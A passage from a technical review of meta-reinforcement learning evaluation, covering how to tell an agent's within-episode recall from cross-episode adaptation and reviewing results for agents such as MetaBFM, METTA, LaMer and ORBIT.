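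Few groups can generate billions of varied tasks, and rewards are often harder to vary than environments. Grigsby and colleagues (the first author also led the work on AMAGO) address this by joining meta-reinforcement learning to another approach, called zero-shot reinforcement learning. In this approach, an agent first practises without rewards. It learns a set of features φ(s) that describe each state, and a policy for every reward that can be written as φ(s)·z, where z is a vector of weights. When it later meets a real reward, it looks for the z that fits best:

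z* = argmin_z Σᵢ (rᵢ − φ(sᵢ)·z)²

The agent then follows the policy it has already learned for that z. Despite the name "zero-shot", the usual version needs a large collection of states with known rewards. With an earlier method, OptiBFM, the agent can instead collect these data as it acts, so the method can be compared directly with meta-reinforcement learning.

The combined agent, MetaBFM, also estimates how the current environment behaves. It has two settings that the user can change at test time. In one mode it follows rewards as an ordinary meta-trained agent does, in another it uses the formula above, and in a third it explores. The formula has an advantage on unfamiliar rewards because it does not depend on which rewards appeared in training. It can still fail if the features leave out something that matters or if the agent never learned the behaviour the task requires.

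Grigsby and colleagues trained MetaBFM on 10,000 variations of a simulated walking robot, with two episodes per trial and a reward only for walking forward. They then tested it on new variations. On walking forward, MetaBFM's reward-following mode did about as well as ordinary meta-reinforcement learning, and its formula-based mode did noticeably worse. When the reward was instead for crouching, walking in a crouch or walking backward, the ordinary agent failed to follow it, while MetaBFM's formula-based mode kept improving well past the two episodes it had trained on.

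A navigation test gave a similar result. The agent had to reach a hidden goal in an unknown wind, and training left out all goals in one quarter of the map. On goals in that quarter, the formula-based mode kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although it was trained with three episodes. These improvements are good evidence that the inner loop transfers to new rewards. Each result comes from at least three training runs.

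In Meta-World, MetaBFM was nearly perfect on six ML1 skills but did not transfer to new ones, staying close to zero on ML45's five held-out skills in both the reward-following and the formula-based modes. A test that varied only the goal would have missed this failure. The ML45 result comes from a single training run, and its hidden goals and 250-step episodes make it harder to compare with ECET's 40%. In a simpler test, the gripper had to reach a hidden point in each of the 50 Meta-World environments. The formula-based mode improved steadily, but the researchers had chosen points near places the agent had already visited while exploring, so the necessary movements were familiar and only the reward was new.

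The ML45 experiments also show how a short test can favour the wrong agent. The setting σ controls how long the formula-based mode's estimate of z stays uncertain. On the training skills, a low σ made the agent settle early and stop improving. A higher σ gave worse performance in the second episode but steady gains through 25 episodes, so a test that stopped after two episodes would have favoured the low σ.

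If testers try each mode on the held-out tasks and report the best result, those tasks are no longer fully held out. Grigsby and colleagues suggest choosing the mode with a separate set of validation tasks or with a rule that the agent applies as it acts.

### Too few training tasks

A gap between an agent's curves on training and held-out tasks is a sign that the agent has memorised the training tasks if the gap narrows when the designer adds more training tasks.

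Grigsby and colleagues showed this in ColorGrid, where they could vary the environment and the reward separately. A hidden scrambling of the map determines what the agent sees as it moves, and a second hidden grid sets the reward in each square. Ordinary meta-reinforcement learning generalised better with more maps or more rewards, but it needed variety in both to close the generalisation gap. The agents learned from recordings of random behaviour, which puts meta-reinforcement learning at some disadvantage, so agents that collect their own data may need fewer tasks.

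Larger networks may need more training tasks. DeepMind compared AdA agents trained on pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks. For networks of the same size, the bigger pool led to higher test scores, and the difference was greater for the larger network. DeepMind suggests that large networks are especially likely to overfit a small pool. The gain was clearest at the 20th percentile of test tasks, so reporting only the median would have hidden part of it. These comparisons used one training run each.

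More training on the same tasks can also widen the gap. In the MAML experiment on ML10, the agent generalised to the test skills early in training but later specialised in the training skills. Testers should therefore plot held-out scores throughout training, using one set of held-out tasks to decide when to stop and another to measure the final result.

### Success by luck

Some papers count a task as solved if the agent succeeds in any of its first k attempts. This number rises even if the agent learns nothing. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

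P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.4, the chance of at least one success is 40% after one attempt, 64% after two and 78% after three. The same agent's adaptation curve is flat at 40%, because it shows the success rate of each attempt separately. An agent that learns from its first attempt should succeed more often on its second.

The any-of-k score can be useful when one success is enough, as in a search for a working program. It is evidence of learning only if it exceeds the score expected from luck. The formula gets that expected score wrong if p is an average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on half the tasks and never on the others. Its average is again 40%, but its chance of at least one success in two attempts is only 0.5 × (1 − 0.2²) = 48%. If it scored 56%, a tester who expected 64% from luck would wrongly conclude that it had learned nothing.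 The tester should apply the formula to each task and then average the results.

The same agent shows why a trial has to continue after a success. If testers stopped each trial at the first success, most of the tasks that reached a second episode would be impossible. The success rate in the second episode would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.6, or about 13%. The curve would fall from 40% to 13% even though the agent's ability had not changed.

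## Telling the two abilities apart in one agent

An agent that fails a task requiring both recall and adaptation may lack either ability, and its score may not show which. The corridor game is a constructed example of this problem, so the scores below follow from its rules rather than from an experiment.

In the full game, an agent with both abilities averages 0.5, 1 and 1 over the three episodes. The adaptation curve is flat at 0.5 for an agent that remembers the colour but loses the rule at each reset, for one that can carry a rule across resets but forgets the colour on the way to the junction, and for one with neither ability.

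### Two controls for the corridor game

A tester can find out which ability an agent lacks by adding two simpler versions of the game. The recall control fixes the rule and shows the light only at the entrance, so the score depends only on remembering the colour. The adaptation control draws a new rule for each trial and keeps the light visible at the junction, so the agent does not need to remember the colour, but it has to use what it learned in the first episode in the later ones.

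| Agent | Full game | Recall control | Adaptation control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and adaptation | 0.5, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 |
| Recall only | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Adaptation only | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 1 |
| Neither | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

Some agent designs have only one of the two abilities. A recurrent agent whose hidden state resets after every episode can recall information within an episode but can't adapt across episodes. A MAML agent without a recurrent state can adapt, though it would usually need more than one episode per update, and it can't recall earlier observations within an episode.

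The recall control works only if the agent has learned that the rule is fixed. An agent trained only on the full game would still treat the rule as unknown and might get the first episode wrong. Training a single agent on a mixture of all three games, with an input that marks the current game, can fix this. Training a separate copy on each game is easier, but it tests the agent's design rather than what one trained agent can do.

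An agent can also fail the adaptation control because its memory is too short. The agent learns the rule from one turn and needs it at the next, eleven steps later, so an agent that cannot remember the colour for ten steps will not remember the rule either. Shortening the corridor to one step in this control removes most of the delay.

The full game is still worth running, because an agent can pass both controls but fail the full game. PEARL with a recurrent policy could fail this way, because its estimator can learn the rule when the light is visible at the turn but not when the light appears ten steps earlier.

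### Averages that hide a memory

Suppose an agent has good recall but was trained only on the rule that red means left. In the full game, it scores 1 in every episode when a trial uses that rule and 0 in every episode when a trial uses the other rule. Averaged over both kinds of trial, its score is 0.5 in every episode, the same as an agent that guesses.

On single trials, this agent always scores 3 or 0, while a guessing agent scores 3 in one trial out of eight, 0 in one out of eight, and 1 or 2 in the rest. Scoring 0 every time under one rule is evidence of recall, because an agent that had forgotten the colour would sometimes be right by chance.

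An average score near 0.5 can also result from an agent always making the same choice. In the T-maze experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agent trained without a summary averaged 0.514 because it always turned the same way, which was right in every maze with one cue and wrong in every maze with the other. In the corridor game, an agent that always turns left would score about 0.5 under either rule, but 1 or 0 for each combination of rule and colour. Testers should therefore report the score for each combination separately.

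### Interventions on a trained agent

Many tasks do not separate the two abilities as neatly as the corridor game does. For these tasks, a tester can change what a trained agent has stored and see how its behaviour changes. The table gives the expected average score in the second episode for an agent with both abilities, assuming the intervention does not disrupt the agent in other ways.

| Intervention | Full game | Recall control | Adaptation control |
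|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear the state at each reset | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clear the state halfway down each corridor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cut the context to 15 steps | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap in a first episode played under the opposite rule | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the recall control every trial has the same rule, so a swapped first episode makes no difference.

**Clearing the agent's state at resets** removes whatever it carries from one episode to the next and leaves its recall within each episode intact. Clearing the state mid-corridor erases both the colour and the rule, so it cannot separate the two abilities.

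The main confound is that clearing the agent's state may put it in a situation it never met in training. The agent starts every trial with a cleared state, but it may never have seen one together with, say, an episode counter at 2. The CountRecall experiment also showed that an agent that loses its memory can do worse than one that never had it. Training a comparison agent under the same restriction addresses both problems. *Memo* (2025) does this for transformers with a baseline whose attention cannot reach earlier episodes.

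Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, used such a comparison to find out what an RL² agent carries across resets. They trained a second agent whose hidden state they cleared after every episode, and they gave it the task's identity from the second episode on. One test had two levers, only one of which gave a reward, with ten pulls per trial and each pull counted as an episode. The other was a corridor with a goal at either the left or the right end and two episodes per trial. Both agents averaged 9.5 out of 10 on the levers and 15.5 steps to the goal in the corridor.

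Alver and Precup conclude that the RL² agent's hidden state acts as a belief about the current task. Their result shows that knowing the task is enough to explain the agent's performance, but the hidden state may also contain other information. Each environment had only two tasks, so the agent had to remember only one bit, and the experiment is weak evidence about richer task distributions.

Clearing an agent's memory can also raise its score. Wang and colleagues trained agents on 500-step trials of MazeRunner, in which the agent must reach three goals in a hidden maze with scrambled controls. They then ran the agents for 4,000 steps on a single map. In the last 500 steps, the agent from *Memo*, which keeps adding summaries to a growing store, reached 1.8 goals, and a transformer with its full history reached 0.8. An agent limited to a buffer of 32 recent steps reached 19.2. Wiping the *Memo*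 agent's memory at the start of every episode prevented its decline, so the stored summaries had been hurting its performance. Wiping did not prevent the full-history transformer's decline, so that agent must have had another problem as well.

Shortening the context to the last K steps removes information by its age, regardless of its kind. At the second junction of the full game, a 15-step window still includes the new light, ten steps back, and the previous turn, eleven steps back, but not the previous light, 21 steps back, so the agent cannot work out the rule. In the adaptation control, the same window is long enough because the light was visible at the previous turn. A drop in score therefore shows that the agent used information from before the window, and the tester has to work out from the timing what that information was.

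*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* uses the window this way, with a short window to limit memory and a long one to let memory span episodes. Before each test, the researchers fill the window with experience from random actions, which avoids starting with an empty one. But if that experience comes from the test task, the first scored episode no longer shows how the agent behaves before it has learned anything about the task.

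An agent that reads only a window of recent steps can also fail for reasons unrelated to memory. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer that read its last 40 steps at every layer. They tested it in Key-to-Door, where the agent must find a hidden key and then a hidden door over repeated episodes. The transformer opened 24.1 doors in 500 steps, while the agent that rewrites a summary opened 29.1. In the last 500 steps of a 4,000-step test, the transformer opened 4.9 and the other agent 46.0. But the transformer labels each step with its position in the sequence, and the longer test included positions it had never trained on, so the smaller gap at 500 steps is better evidence that older steps mattered.

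**Swapping the history.** Replacing the agent's earlier episodes with episodes from another task tests whether the agent uses their content. In the corridor game, clearing the state lowers the second-episode score to 0.5, because the agent has to guess. Swapping in a history from the opposite rule lowers it to 0, because the agent follows the wrong rule. A fall below chance is stronger evidence than a fall to chance, because it is hard to explain by general disruption. The tester has to choose a history from the opposite rule deliberately, because half of randomly chosen histories would supply the correct rule and the average score would be 0.5 again.

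Wang and colleagues saw this kind of misdirection in Key-to-Door. When they gave the agent a summary from a different room, it started its next episode by going to where that room's key had been.

A longer history gives an agent more input as well as more information, so the replacement history should be equally long. In *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026) controlled for length in a small synthetic test. A transformer saw a few earlier actions and their rewards, then had to choose the best of eleven actions for a hidden goal.

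| History given to the transformer | Best action chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7% |
| Two steps from the current episode | 88.5% |
| Equally long history from unrelated tasks | 11.7% |
| Current episode plus 24 steps from the same task | 95.4% |
| Told the goal | 95.5% |

A longer history alone gave no benefit. When Lin and colleagues drew a new sample of unrelated history, the transformer's choice never changed, which suggests that it had learned in training to ignore such history. An agent trained on relevant history would be more likely to follow the wrong history, as in Key-to-Door. The test involved a single decision, so it shows which information is useful but not how an agent would use it over a long episode.

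The opposite swap gives an agent helpful history before it begins. In the corridor game, loading the first episode from a trial with the same rule should raise the score in the next trial's first episode from 0.5 to 1. *VLRLA* (2026) tried this with robot policies that take images and instructions as input. With history from an earlier run of the same task in a different starting arrangement, initial success rose from about 0.55 to 0.7 when adjusting a bottle and from about 0.65 to 0.85 when placing a cup. To show that the gain came from knowledge of the task, a tester should also load history from another task, since any history might help a robot get started.

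Testing the agent on new tasks shows whether an ability depends on having seen the same tasks in training. For instance, a corridor with blue and yellow lights would test whether the agent can remember and use colours it has never had to act on. If it fails, it may not have been able to tell the colours apart, remember them or learn the rule. Running both controls with the new colours would narrow down the cause.

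Alver and Precup's account suggests why adaptation may fail on new tasks. If the hidden state acts as a belief over the training tasks, the agent cannot represent a task outside them. They give the example of a simulated robot that trained to run forward and then could not learn to run backward.

Testers should also decide whether to clear the memory when the task changes. Leaving it in place also tests whether the agent can discard old information. When Wang and colleagues changed the Key-to-Door room every 500 steps without clearing the memory, their agent averaged 9.4 doors in each later room and recovered in only about a third of them. Every other agent averaged fewer than two doors per later room, although most had done well in their first room. These scores reflect a failure to replace old knowledge, which a test that cleared the memory would have missed.

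### An early hybrid

These interventions are easier to interpret when an agent has separate stores. An early example comes from Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, who noticed that an RL² agent clears its hidden state at the end of a trial and has to explore again if the same task returns. They added a store that saves the LSTM's internal state, called the cell state, at the end of each trial, together with a cue that identifies the task. When a similar cue appears later, the agent retrieves the saved state and adds it to the current one:

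c_t = i_t ∘ c_new + f_t ∘ c_{t−1} + r_t ∘ c_saved

Here ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and i, f and r are gates with values between 0 and 1. They control how much the new input, the previous state and the saved state contribute.

Ritter and colleagues call the store "episodic memory", but their "episode" is a full exposure to one task, which corresponds to a trial. The store therefore carries knowledge between separate trials of the same task and does not provide within-episode memory. The LSTM handles everything during a trial.

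In one experiment, the agent faced ten levers, one of which paid out 90% of the time and the others 10%. A handwritten character, drawn differently each time, identified each task. With its weights frozen, the agent with a memory store lost less reward each time a task returned, while an agent without the store did not improve in this way. Both agents learned within a single exposure to a task, so the comparison isolates the effect of the store. In a small maze, the agent with the store explored on its first visit and took one of the shortest routes to the goal on its second.

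Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Control as Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, then tested two kinds of learning in one agent. In each round, the agent chose an action that usually led to one of two states. One state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these odds sometimes swapped. In half of the rounds, the agent also saw a cue from at least 25 rounds earlier. If it reached the same state as in that earlier round, it got the same reward. Recent rewards were the agent's only guide in rounds without a cue, but in rounds with one it could also use its memory of the earlier round.

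The agent earned more in rounds with a cue than in rounds without one, and in cued rounds it earned clearly more than a control agent whose r gate stayed at zero. But it still partly followed recent rewards when the cue made them useless. Testers can miss this interference between the two kinds of learning if they measure each one alone.

In *The Emergence of Abstract and Episodic Neurons in Episodic Meta-RL*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and Spranger (2021) looked for a similar division inside the LSTM. In each trial, their agent had to look at a central cross and then choose the rewarded object from a pair. Pairs sometimes returned in later trials. After training, about 25% of the r gates were almost fully open and about 30% were almost closed. They called the neurons behind open gates "episodic" and those behind closed gates "abstract", and tested the labels by setting each group to zero.

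Silencing the episodic neurons cut the agent's first-choice performance on returning pairs by 30% but hardly affected how quickly it found the cross. Silencing the abstract neurons made it slower to find the cross. This is good evidence that the two groups have different functions, but the division is not complete. The choice of object also gradually worsened as more of the abstract neurons were silenced. AlKhamissi and colleagues analysed only the best 30 of 50 trained agents, and setting neurons to zero may produce states that never occurred in training. The division also differs from the one between recall and adaptation, because the episodic neurons hold facts about one task while the abstract neurons support a skill that every task requires.

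### METTA

METTA, from October 2026, has one memory for the current episode and another for earlier episodes of the trial. The within-episode memory is itself a small network, f_W, whose weights W change at every step. The agent turns its latest state, action and reward into three vectors: a key k, a value v and a query q. It then takes a gradient step that makes the small network better at predicting v from k:

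W_t = W_{t−1} − η_t ∇_W ½‖f_W(k_t) − v_t‖²

Here η_t is a learned step size. The agent reads the memory by passing q through the updated network. The memory's gradient steps use only a prediction error and happen continually, unlike MAML's.

At the end of each episode, the agent saves the memory's last output as a summary and resets W to its learned starting value. In later episodes, an attention layer compares the memory's current output with all earlier summaries and retrieves what is relevant. The policy receives the retrieved information and the current state. The outer loop trains the whole system on the rewards from full trials, and during testing only W and the stored summaries change.

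This design reduces the computation needed for long trials. Over H episodes of T steps, computation grows with H²T, compared with H²T² for a transformer that attends to every past step. In tests with episodes of 500 steps, METTA's memory took about 2.2 milliseconds per step, while ECET took 105 milliseconds with 25 episodes in its context. For very short episodes, METTA's memory was slower than ECET with five episodes in its context.

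In *METTA*, the agent was trained on trials of five Meta-World episodes and tested on trials of 25. Averaged over five training runs, it succeeded in over 50% of attempts at the held-out skills of ML10 and ML45, well ahead of all the other agents compared. Because the goal was visible in both benchmarks, the agent mainly had to identify the skill.

PointMaze tests search more directly. The agent gets a reward only when it reaches a hidden goal, which stays in place for ten episodes. METTA visited 45% of the open squares on average, compared with 25% for ECET and 33% for TrMRL. The squares METTA visited in consecutive episodes overlapped by 79%, compared with 94% for ECET and 100% for TrMRL. TrMRL covered the same squares every time, which suggests that earlier failures did not change its search. High overlap is a bad sign only before the agent finds the goal, because afterwards it should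 repeat the best route.

The appendix to *METTA* reports results for versions of the agent with parts removed or replaced. The researchers trained each version from scratch, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

| Change to METTA | Held-out ML10 skills | Held-out PointMaze tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory updates within an episode | Little change | Large drop |
| No attention to earlier episodes | Success stays around 30% | Near zero for the first 500,000 training steps, then slow improvement |
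| GRU (a recurrent network) or Mamba as the within-episode memory | Much lower | Lower |
| Simpler, single-layer memory network | Somewhat lower | Much lower |

These experiments only partly separate the two memories. Removing the attention layer is the cleaner test because the within-episode memory resets after every episode, so without attention the agent has no information from earlier episodes. The fall from over 50% to around 30% on ML10 is therefore good evidence that the agent adapts across episodes.

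Turning off the memory updates is harder to interpret, because the summaries come from the same memory. By the paper's equations, if the memory never updates, its output depends only on the current step. Each summary would then describe only the last step of its episode, and the attention layer would have little to retrieve. The large drop on PointMaze could come from worse memory within episodes, worse summaries of earlier episodes, or both.

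A further test used ML1's pushing task, where the goal is hidden. The first episode avoids this problem because there are no summaries yet. The agent with updates succeeded much more often in that episode, so the gain must come from its within-episode memory. The agent without updates improved over the trial but was still behind after 25 episodes. However, the hidden goal stays the same for the whole trial, so this experiment shows fast learning about the task, not recall of a passing cue.

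The researchers also never removed both memories at once. With all four versions of an agent, a tester could calculate how far the two memories depend on each other:

interaction = S_both − S_within − S_across + S_neither

where S is the score with both memories, only the within-episode one, only the cross-episode one, or neither. In the second episode of the full corridor game, this gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. Removing either memory costs half a point, and removing both costs the same half point. A tester who removed them only one at a time might wrongly add the two losses together.

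None of METTA's benchmarks tests only whether an agent can remember a cue. The recall control would test this. If the two memories work as intended, METTA should still score 1 on that control without its attention layer, but fall to 0.5 without its memory updates.

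## Training language models to learn across attempts

METTA stores the current episode and earlier episodes in separate memories. An agent built on a language model usually keeps both in its context, the text it reads before each action. It is therefore easy to give such an agent a record of its earlier attempts, but harder to find out what the agent uses the record for.

### The two loops in a language model

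As in RL², the outer loop trains the weights θ on the rewards from whole trials, and the inner loop changes no weights. The data of the trial so far, D, is text in the context, and the adapted policy is the same network reading more text:

π_φ(a | s) = π_θ(a | s, D)

Unlike an RL² agent, a language model begins meta-training with knowledge from pretraining on large amounts of text. It may already know the rules of a game that the designer kept out of meta-training. It can also respond to new information in its context, an ability called in-context learning.

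A model may not use earlier attempts even when they are in its context. *LatentGym* illustrates this with a guessing game in which the hidden number, supposedly anywhere from 1 to 1,000, was always one of the same three. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash received no hint of the pattern. In later games they repeatedly went back to halving the range, although the earlier answers were in their context.

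The outer loop can also train a prompt instead of weights. In *Meta-TTL* (2026), an actor receives only its standing instructions and the current observation. After each episode, a second model reads the history and rewrites those instructions. The outer loop improves the prompt that the second model follows when rewriting them. In the corridor game, such an actor could carry the rule into the next episode but would not retain the colour on the way to the junction.

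### LaMer: credit across episodes

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, introduced LaMer, which trains the weights for up to three attempts at the same task. A training trial runs as follows:

1. The model plays an episode. If it succeeds, the trial ends.
2. If it fails, the program asks it to write a reflection, which says what went wrong and gives a plan for the next attempt.
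3. The program returns the environment to the same initial state and adds the failed attempt and the reflection to the context.
4. The model tries again, until it succeeds or has used all three episodes.

The program credits each action with rewards from its own episode and from later ones. For an action at step t of episode n, the cross-episode return is

C_{n,t} = g_{n,t} + δG_{n+1} + δ²G_{n+2} + … + δ^{H−n}G_H

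where g_{n,t} is the discounted reward from step t to the end of episode n, G_m is the return of episode m, and δ is the cross-episode discount. The default δ is 0.6. Ignoring the usual discount for steps within an episode, a success in episode three is therefore worth 0.6² = 0.36 of its full value to an action in episode one. A success earns 10, so the action receives 3.6.

A trial ends at the first success, so δ determines whether using an attempt to explore is worthwhile. Suppose one strategy succeeds on the first attempt half the time and otherwise keeps failing. Another uses the first attempt to gather information and always succeeds on the second. If success on the first attempt is worth 1, the first strategy is worth 0.5 on average and the second is worth δ, so exploring is better when δ is above 0.5. In the experiments, a δ of around 0.6 worked best in two environments, but 0.9 worked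 better in MineSweeper.

Reflection is the inner loop here. The training program also rewards each reflection based on the result of the next episode, so the model learns to write notes that help it in that episode. These notes work much like the hidden state in RL², but people can read them.

Jiang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For each task, the model played eight trials of up to three episodes under LaMer and 24 separate episodes under each baseline, so the data budget was the same. The strongest baseline was GiGPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for language agents, which LaMer also used to update the model's weights. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, MineSweeper is a game about clearing a grid without opening a hidden mine, and Webshop is a simulated online shop.

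| Environment | Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Single-episode (GiGPO) | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | Single-episode (GiGPO) | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | Single-episode (GiGPO) | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

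After three attempts, LaMer led the baseline by 11.8 points on Sokoban, 19.3 on MineSweeper and 13.9 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the MineSweeper and Webshop figures.) LaMer's first attempts were worse than the baseline's on MineSweeper and Webshop, as one would expect from an agent that uses them partly to explore.

The baseline in the table had no record of its earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues gave it past episodes and reflections, it solved 47.9%, 60.4% and 74.0% of tasks within three attempts. LaMer still led by 8.0, 14.0 and 15.1 points, so most of its advantage came from the training rather than from having the record.

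Jiang and colleagues also trained agents with different records of earlier attempts. An agent given only reflections solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles, 80.5% of MineSweeper boards and 92.8% of Webshop tasks, more than an agent given both reflections and past episodes. An agent given only past episodes solved 34.8% of Sokoban puzzles, fewer than the single-episode baseline. They suggest that reflections help because they are shorter and more focused.

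LaMer took about twice as long to train as the baseline because each LaMer episode can start only after the previous one ends, while the baseline's episodes can all run at once.

The paper tested transfer in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, by training on four kinds of chore and holding out two. On the held-out chores, the success rate was 81.0% for cooling an object and putting it away, compared with 58.1% for single-episode training, and 50.2% for putting away two objects, compared with 36.0%. The paper gives only one success rate per chore, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better first attempts and how much from learning during the trial. Cooling an object also closely resembles heating one, which was a training chore.

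### Repeated chances and fixed layouts

In LaMer's main results, a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so scores can rise just because the agent gets more chances. The baseline gained little from extra chances because single-episode training had made its attempts more alike. On its second attempt, LaMer solved 40% of the MineSweeper boards it had failed at first, while the baseline solved 6% of those it had failed. But LaMer's attempts were also more varied, and an agent with varied attempts would have recovered from some failures even without memory. Emptying the trained LaMer agent's context before each attempt would show how much variety alone achieves, but Jiang and colleagues do not report that test.

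Some of LaMer's advantage comes from a better general policy. With a different model, Llama3.1-8B, its lead over the baseline on Sokoban was already 11.7 points on the first attempt and grew only to 14.0 after three. On MineSweeper the lead grew from 8.6 to 23.4 points, which is better evidence of adaptation.

Every attempt in a trial also starts from the same state. In MineSweeper the mines stay where they were, so the agent can benefit just from remembering which square exploded. This is cross-episode adaptation, like remembering the goal on the circle, but it doesn't show that the agent has learned anything useful on a different board. Nothing is hidden in Sokoban, so a second attempt gives the agent a chance to replace a bad plan rather than to use a newly discovered fact about the task.

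A later comparison by another team was less favourable to LaMer. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained it on the same Qwen3-4B model but let the model reason at length before acting. By the final episode, LaMer's success rate was lower than GiGPO's on Sokoban (0.688 to 0.719) and Webshop (0.703 to 0.797), slightly higher on ALFWorld (0.898 to 0.883) and much higher at tic-tac-toe (0.602 to 0.414). These results show that LaMer's advantage depends on the set-up, but they don't refute the original results, because the settings differed in other ways too and LaMer was a baseline for Yang and colleagues' own method.

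Their method, MAGE, rewards improvement from one episode to the next. With G₀ = 0, the rewards add up to the last return:

(G₁ − G₀) + (G₂ − G₁) + (G₃ − G₂) = G₃

Without discounting, this is the same as scoring only the last episode (E = H − 1). But Yang and colleagues use a cross-episode discount of 0.6, so the terms no longer cancel completely. If the discount works as in LaMer, an action in episode one receives 0.4G₁ + 0.24G₂ + 0.36G₃, so success in the earlier episodes still adds to the return. MAGE reached 100% on Webshop, but that score again counts success in any attempt so far.

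### Credit for later answers

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes MR-Search, an agent that answers a question by searching Wikipedia, reflects on its work and tries again. At test time nobody tells it whether an answer was right. The researchers scored only its last answer, so making several attempts did not give it several chances to score.

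With Qwen2.5-7B, MR-Search averaged 46.0% across seven sets of questions, and an agent trained on single episodes averaged 43.5%. Xiao and colleagues also trained a version that still made several attempts but gave earlier attempts no credit for later answers. That version averaged 43.8%, so nearly all the gain depended on that credit. Giving the single-episode agent extra reflection turns helped only slightly. Taking the most common answer from several independent attempts by that agent was less accurate than MR-Search.

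Leaving the first two of four episodes unscored (E = 2) lowered accuracy on all seven sets but raised it from 41.3% to 43.2% on ASearcher, a harder set that requires longer searches. Unscored exploration seems to improve accuracy only when there is a lot to find.

These results are better evidence about credit assignment than about adaptation to a hidden task. Wikipedia doesn't reset between answers and the agent keeps its notes, so each trial is one long episode under the convention that a new episode starts only at a real reset.

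### ORBIT: learning in games left out of training

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, tested whether the ability to learn across attempts transfers to new games. They used their method, ORBIT, to train Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and a simplified Blackjack, and held out Maze and Mastermind for testing.

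Each trial has three episodes, and the reward is the number of successes. Rewards are not discounted across episodes, so an action in episode one gets full credit for a success in episode three. The model keeps the whole record of the trial in its context. It is not asked to reflect, but its instructions say that the task stays the same and that it should use what it learned earlier.

In Maze, the agent sees only the four neighbouring squares and has nine steps to reach the goal. In Mastermind, it has three guesses per episode to find a code of three different digits from 1 to 6. There are 120 possible codes, so an agent that remembers earlier feedback has a large advantage in the third episode. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last two columns show how many new states the agent visited after failing in every earlier episode.

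| Training | Maze, episode 3 success | Mastermind, episode 3 success | New states in episode 2 | New states in episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.22 | 0.27 | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| Single episodes | 0.45 | 0.21 | 4.11 | 1.27 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 | 4.69 | 1.48 |

Lin, Zhu and colleagues plot success in each episode separately, which gives an adaptation curve that cannot rise just because the model gets repeated chances. ORBIT's curve rose throughout on both games, while the curve for single-episode training levelled off or fell.

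The evidence is much stronger for Mastermind than for Maze. With 256 test mazes, the gap of 0.10 is only a little over two standard errors, and the standard error doesn't include variation between training runs. In the exploration counts, single-episode training produced most of the increase in new states, and ORBIT added only 0.58 in the second episode and 0.21 in the third. Each agent's counts also come from a different set of failed tasks.

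Two games are a small sample of possible tasks, and both are familiar. Qwen3's pretraining data almost certainly included descriptions of Mastermind, so ORBIT did not have to teach the model the game. ORBIT seems instead to have transferred the habit of using feedback from earlier episodes. As in LaMer, the code or map stayed the same throughout each trial.

The paper also defines a measure of how much reward an agent loses by having to learn. In the notation used here, the in-context regret on task M is

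Regret_H(M) = H·J*(M) − 𝔼[G₁ + G₂ + … + G_H]

where J*(M) is the best expected return per episode for an agent that knows the task. A good learner's regret grows slowly as H increases.

In the corridor game, the best possible learner averages 2.5 out of 3, so its regret is 0.5. It could reach zero only by knowing the rule before its first turn. A tester should therefore subtract the regret of the best learner that starts without knowing the rule, rather than compare an agent's regret with zero. The tester should also average over many tasks, because an agent's first guess affects its regret on any one task. For example, an agent that always starts by assuming red means left has a regret of 0 under that rule and 1 under the other, although it learns equally well in both cases.

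For their success curves, Lin, Zhu and colleagues used reference agents that start without knowing the solution. The Mastermind agent searches every possible guess and reply, so it gives a true upper limit. The Maze agent plans with hand-chosen bonuses for visiting new squares, so a better strategy might exist.

In February 2026, the largest ORBIT model, with 14 billion parameters, matched GPT-5.2 on average across the two games. The comparison used the December 11, 2025 version of GPT-5.2, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. When comparing model sizes, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best third-episode success on Maze and Mastermind. Selecting the checkpoint on these held-out games makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

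### Removing the history

Neither LaMer's nor ORBIT's evaluation tests the trained agent with its earlier episodes removed. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on general-purpose models in *Learn2Play Bench*. They wrote 20 text games with rules that a model could not have learned in pretraining. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not. The models played five or ten episodes of each game with their weights fixed.

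One version of each agent kept the full record of earlier episodes, up to its context limit, and another kept only the current episode. The learning gain is the average score in the last few episodes minus the average in the first few, with scores from all the games first put on a common scale.

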